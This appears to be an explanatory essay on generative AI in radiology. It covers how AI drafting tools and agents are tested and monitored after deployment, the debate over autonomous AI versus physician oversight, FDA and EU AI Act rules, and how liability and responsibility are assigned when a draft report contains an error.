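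No trial could cover every combination of findings that a draft report might contain. Twenty findings that can each be present or absent give 2²⁰, or more than a million, combinations, even before counting side, size or change since the last film. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA similarly wrote that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" to a generative device.

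A trial could still support a claim about one finding, for example that drafts mention 90% of the pneumothoraces visible on CT. It could also support a claim about radiologists using the software, for example that those who edit drafts miss no more fractures than those who work without them. The second claim matters more to patients because it accounts for both what the drafts omit and how often radiologists catch the omissions. But it holds only for radiologists similar to those in the trial, working at a similar pace with the same version of the model. Neither result would establish that "There is no consolidation" is true of the emergency patient.

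Agents are harder to test because they don't always take the same steps. An agent with five steps and three options at each can follow 3⁵, or 243, different routes. Suppose a developer tests it on 3,000 patients, and in 1% of runs the archive search fails and the agent relies on an old report instead. The trial then contains only 30 examples of that route. If none of the 30 ends in an error, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as

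> 3/n = 3/30 = 10%

When n attempts produce no failures, a standard approximation to the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is 3/n. For the agent as a whole, 3,000 runs without an error would put the limit at 0.1%. A developer could make the same trial more informative by allowing the agent fewer routes, but the agent would then be less flexible.

### Catching failures after deployment

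A hospital can make up for some of these gaps by continuing to test a tool after adopting it. In May 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, developed with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters* (2026) reports that the parameter calls on organisations to keep an inventory of their AI tools, test each one locally before use, and watch for drift and safety risks.

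The simplest form of monitoring is to keep a few hundred films with known answers and run the software on them after every update. That would reveal a faulty new version, but not a change in the hospital's scanners or patients.

The hospital has to use current cases to catch those changes. Hall (2026), in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, describes a method from Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies. A language model extracts the findings from each signed report and compares them with the AI's output. Radiologists then review a sample of cases where the report and the AI agree and a sample where they disagree, and apply the error rates from those samples to the remaining cases.

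Reviewing the cases of agreement is essential. Suppose that the report and the AI agree on 9,500 of 10,000 films and disagree on 500, and that radiologists re-read 200 of each:

| | Films | Errors in the 200 re-read | Estimated errors in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report and AI agree | 9,500 | 4 (2%) | 190 |
| Report and AI disagree | 500 | 60 (30%) | 150 |

More than half of the estimated errors are on films where nothing looked wrong. The estimate of 190 is based on only four errors, so the true number could easily be between 50 and 480.

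When AI drafts the report, agreement between the draft and the signed report is even less informative, since the signed report starts out as the AI's text. A broken rib that the draft omitted and the radiologist missed would count as agreement. Reviewers would therefore have to read the images without seeing the draft or the signed report, which is slow and expensive.

A single hospital would also struggle to notice when software starts missing more cases of a rare finding. Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 chest films a month and 20 of them show a pneumothorax. If an update raised the software's miss rate from 5% to 10%, the expected number of misses would rise from one a month to two, which nobody could tell from chance. After a year, the difference between about 12 misses and 24 would be fairly clear, but the software would have missed a pneumothorax in about 12 more patients. Fifty such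 hospitals that pooled their results could expect 100 misses instead of 50 in the first month. This is a good argument for shared data services such as the college's Assess-AI, although a pooled average could hide a problem with one hospital's scanner.

The American Hospital Association told the FDA that smaller, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. So the hospitals with the fewest radiologists to check drafts may also be the least able to monitor the software.

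### Would the AI do better without the physician?

If good results justify relying on an AI, they might also justify removing the physician who checks it. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and their co-authors make that case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026). They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and physicians lose skills by relying on them. Once AI alone consistently beats physicians alone, they argue, a physician who tries to correct it will probably make the results worse. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports their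 prediction that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some, maybe many, workflows by 2030.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the physician corrects, and r the share of its correct answers that the physician wrongly overrules. The physician improves on the AI only if

> (1 − a) × c > a × r

If the AI is right in 90% of cases and the physician corrects 40% of its errors, the physician helps as long as r, the share of the AI's correct conclusions that the physician wrongly overrules, is below 4.4%. If the AI is right in 98% of cases and the physician still corrects 40% of its errors, r has to stay below 0.8%. As the AI improves, a physician has to overrule it more selectively to help. A physician who can verify a conclusion on the film is far more likely to manage this than one who is guessing when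 to trust the software.

According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site that summarised reporting by Wired, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the cited studies were simulations rather than the blinded experiments that medicine prefers, and that some contradicted the article's conclusions. He pointed to a February 2026 study in which most patients couldn't get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. Emanuel answered that the article predicts what AI will be able to do in four years.

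Whyte is right about at least part of the evidence. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists a comparison in simulated examinations among the studies behind the article. His example is less relevant, because it concerns patients using a chatbot, while the disputed claim is that physicians make a good AI worse.

TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* describes a study in *Science* that has some bearing on that claim. On five written cases about managing patients, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9 percentage points higher than physicians who used GPT-4. The physicians had an older model, which weakens this result as evidence for using AI alone. o1-preview also scored 41.0 points higher than GPT-4 alone, so the physicians with GPT-4 scored only about 1 point lower than GPT-4 by itself. They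 scored about 6.5 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. On these cases, then, the physicians did not improve on GPT-4's score, but there is little sign that they did harm.

In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad notes that the essay's authors profit from AI companies, but he finds the claim plausible and adds that most JAMA essays come from people with similar financial interests. The stronger reason for caution in radiology is that none of the five tasks is reading a scan. The argument requires AI alone to be consistently better than physicians, and it was not yet so in the Mayo Clinic study, where unedited AI drafts had more critical errors than radiologists' reports.

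Whyte also told Owens that he doesn't consider "simply performing a diagnostic test" to be the practice of medicine. If that includes interpreting a scan, his view of medicine still covers the work of a physician at the bedside but excludes most of what a radiologist does.

### American rules for software that reads images

In the United States, some software escapes device regulation because a clinician can check the basis of its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts a software function that meets four conditions:

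- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

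The condition about independent review comes close to a legal requirement for verification. The FDA's revised guidance on the exemption, issued in January 2026, is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The FDA can't remove the condition about images through guidance, because Congress wrote it into the statute.

Software that analyses a chest film is therefore a medical device, however easily a radiologist can check its results. The rule makes sense for a program that predicts weak pumping of the heart, because nobody can review the basis for that prediction on the film. But it also applies to a program that draws a box around a pneumothorax, which a radiologist can check. A program that reads only the radiologist's typed findings and suggests when to scan a nodule again could qualify for the exemption if it shows the guideline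 it used. If an agent also measured the nodule on the film, that function would not qualify.

Most radiology software reaches the American market through premarket notification (510(k)), in which a developer shows that a product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. This process suits a new pneumothorax detector better than a model that writes reports, which may have no similar product to be compared with. In February 2026 the American College of Radiology (2026) commented on a petition to exempt radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from this notification. Granting the petition would increase reliance on monitoring software after it reaches the market.

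The FDA has not yet published rules for generative tools. On 18 August 2026 it released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments on its questions until 19 October. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes its proposals. The FDA would judge risk by the consequences of a wrong output and by what the software does, with four levels of activity. The examples here are invented:

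| Activity | Example in radiology |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Describes a nodule in a draft |
| Directs an action | Recommends a CT in six months |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Books the CT after a radiologist approves |
| Fully autonomous | Issues a report on a normal film with no radiologist involved |

Before approval, a device would be tested on standard sets of cases, much as physicians are examined. The developer would then confirm the results clinically, perhaps by running the software silently alongside normal care. DHInsights reports that the FDA might compare a device with a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician, and might test the clinician and the software as a team if hospitals will use them that way. A team test would suit drafting software well because the results would include omissions that radiologists fail to catch.

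All these proposals concern performance, so on this point the FDA is closer to London's view than to the AMA's 2025 policy on explainable tools. The agency does consider, to some extent, whether users can spot mistakes. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that software for patients may need stricter controls because patients lack the expertise to recognise errors. The same reasoning would partly apply to an emergency physician who can't read the film.

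The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says that, in her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do this. Its reluctance seems justified for rare findings, because one hospital might need a year to notice that the software had become twice as likely to miss them. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) adds that the approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

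### European duties and their new dates

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a form of explanation, though mainly for the people who use a system. Medical software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess it before sale. This includes a2z-Drafter, a class IIb device.

Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" allows for products that can provide little such information.

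The Act also requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act explicitly names. A radiologist's signature alone would not meet these duties if the radiologist had no practical way to disagree. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

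High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for radiology, because a missed nodule may not be diagnosed as cancer until much later.

The Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role, but only if the system falls under a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes the triage of emergency patients but not medical devices as such, so a patient whose radiologist used drafting software would generally have no right to an explanation under this provision.

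None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Until August 2028, drafting software in Europe has to satisfy the medical device rules, which require clinical evidence and surveillance after sale but no explanation of individual outputs.

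### Who answers for an error

Under American malpractice law, a physician is liable for harming a patient by failing to give the care that a reasonable colleague would have given. A patient can also sue a manufacturer over a defective product, but proving a defect is hard when nobody can trace how the software reached its output. In the AMA's March 2026 survey, physicians ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory actions that would make them trust and use AI tools more.

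Experiments with mock jurors suggest why physicians are uneasy. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed it, and 73% when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were about 65%, 64% and 79%. Participants were therefore more likely to side against a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI, but agreeing with an incorrect one gave the radiologist no clear protection.

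Information about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from about 73% to 49%. Participants read short written accounts and didn't deliberate as a jury would, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. Still, the results show that a radiologist who doubts an AI's finding has a legal motive to accept it, or at least to order another scan. This motive adds to automation bias and could lead to unnecessary tests.

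The AMA's House of Delegates addressed physicians' liability on 9 November 2026. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will lobby for laws that protect physicians from liability to patients for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice. It also holds that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the physician, should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. Вести.ru's *Axios*, a Russian summary of the American outlet's report, adds that the AMA would extend liability to institutions that require their staff to use such systems.

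Protecting physicians from liability when they reject AI advice would remove the motive to accept it that the mock jurors created. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether the protection covers a radiologist who dismissed a correct finding without looking at the film. They could limit it to physicians who examined the evidence and recorded why they disagreed.

Vendors and radiologists will also dispute what counts as "defective." Suppose the emergency patient's draft omits the broken rib and the radiologist misses it too. If the vendor disclosed that one draft in eight omits something and told radiologists to read every film in full, it could argue that the product worked as described. If that argument succeeded, the radiologist would be responsible for the omission under ordinary malpractice law, and the AMA's policy would change little.

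European law will make it easier to sue the vendor. A revised directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely, so an AI system's opacity can count against its manufacturer.

Physicians can also lose their licences, whether or not anyone sues. On 12 November 2026, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American physicians, released a report from a joint forum. NewsBreak's *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists the report's priorities as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The federation had convened a group in October to draft recommendations for boards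 that oversee the use of clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026).

### Responsibility for a conclusion that nobody could check

People are usually to blame only for outcomes they could influence and reasonably have foreseen. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. A radiologist who signs drafts at a pace set by someone else could end up in that position.

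There are still two arguments for holding the physician who signs the report responsible. An injured patient needs someone to answer for the report, and a physician who expects to answer for it has a reason to check it. Both arguments depend on the physician being able to do something about the error, and liability doesn't make physicians better at seeing a heart's pumping function on a chest film.

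Medicine already deals with this problem in laboratory testing. A physician who acts on a wrong potassium level from an analyser is generally not at fault, but may be if the value made no sense for that patient and nobody repeated the test. By the same standard, a cardiologist who receives a program's prediction that the heart is pumping weakly should answer for the decision to rely on it. That includes checking whether the program had been tested on such patients and whether an ultrasound scan of the heart was available to confirm the result. The vendor and the hospital should answer for faults in the program that no physician could have detected.

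The pneumothorax is different, because the radiologist can see the lung edge and can fairly be held responsible for a false report of it. The same is true of the broken rib if the radiologist had time to look at the ribs. A hospital that allowed 20 seconds for a film that takes a minute to read would share the blame. KFF reports that California has enacted a law, due to take effect in January 2027, requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians who use AI retain independent judgement. The law will put part of the duty on the employer.

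A radiologist can't check the statement "Unchanged since the earlier film" in a draft report if the software doesn't provide the earlier film and the radiologist can't find it. The radiologist is not to blame for the false comparison in the draft, but can still delete the sentence. Signing the report with the sentence left in would present a comparison that nobody had made as a physician's finding, and the radiologist can fairly be held responsible for that.
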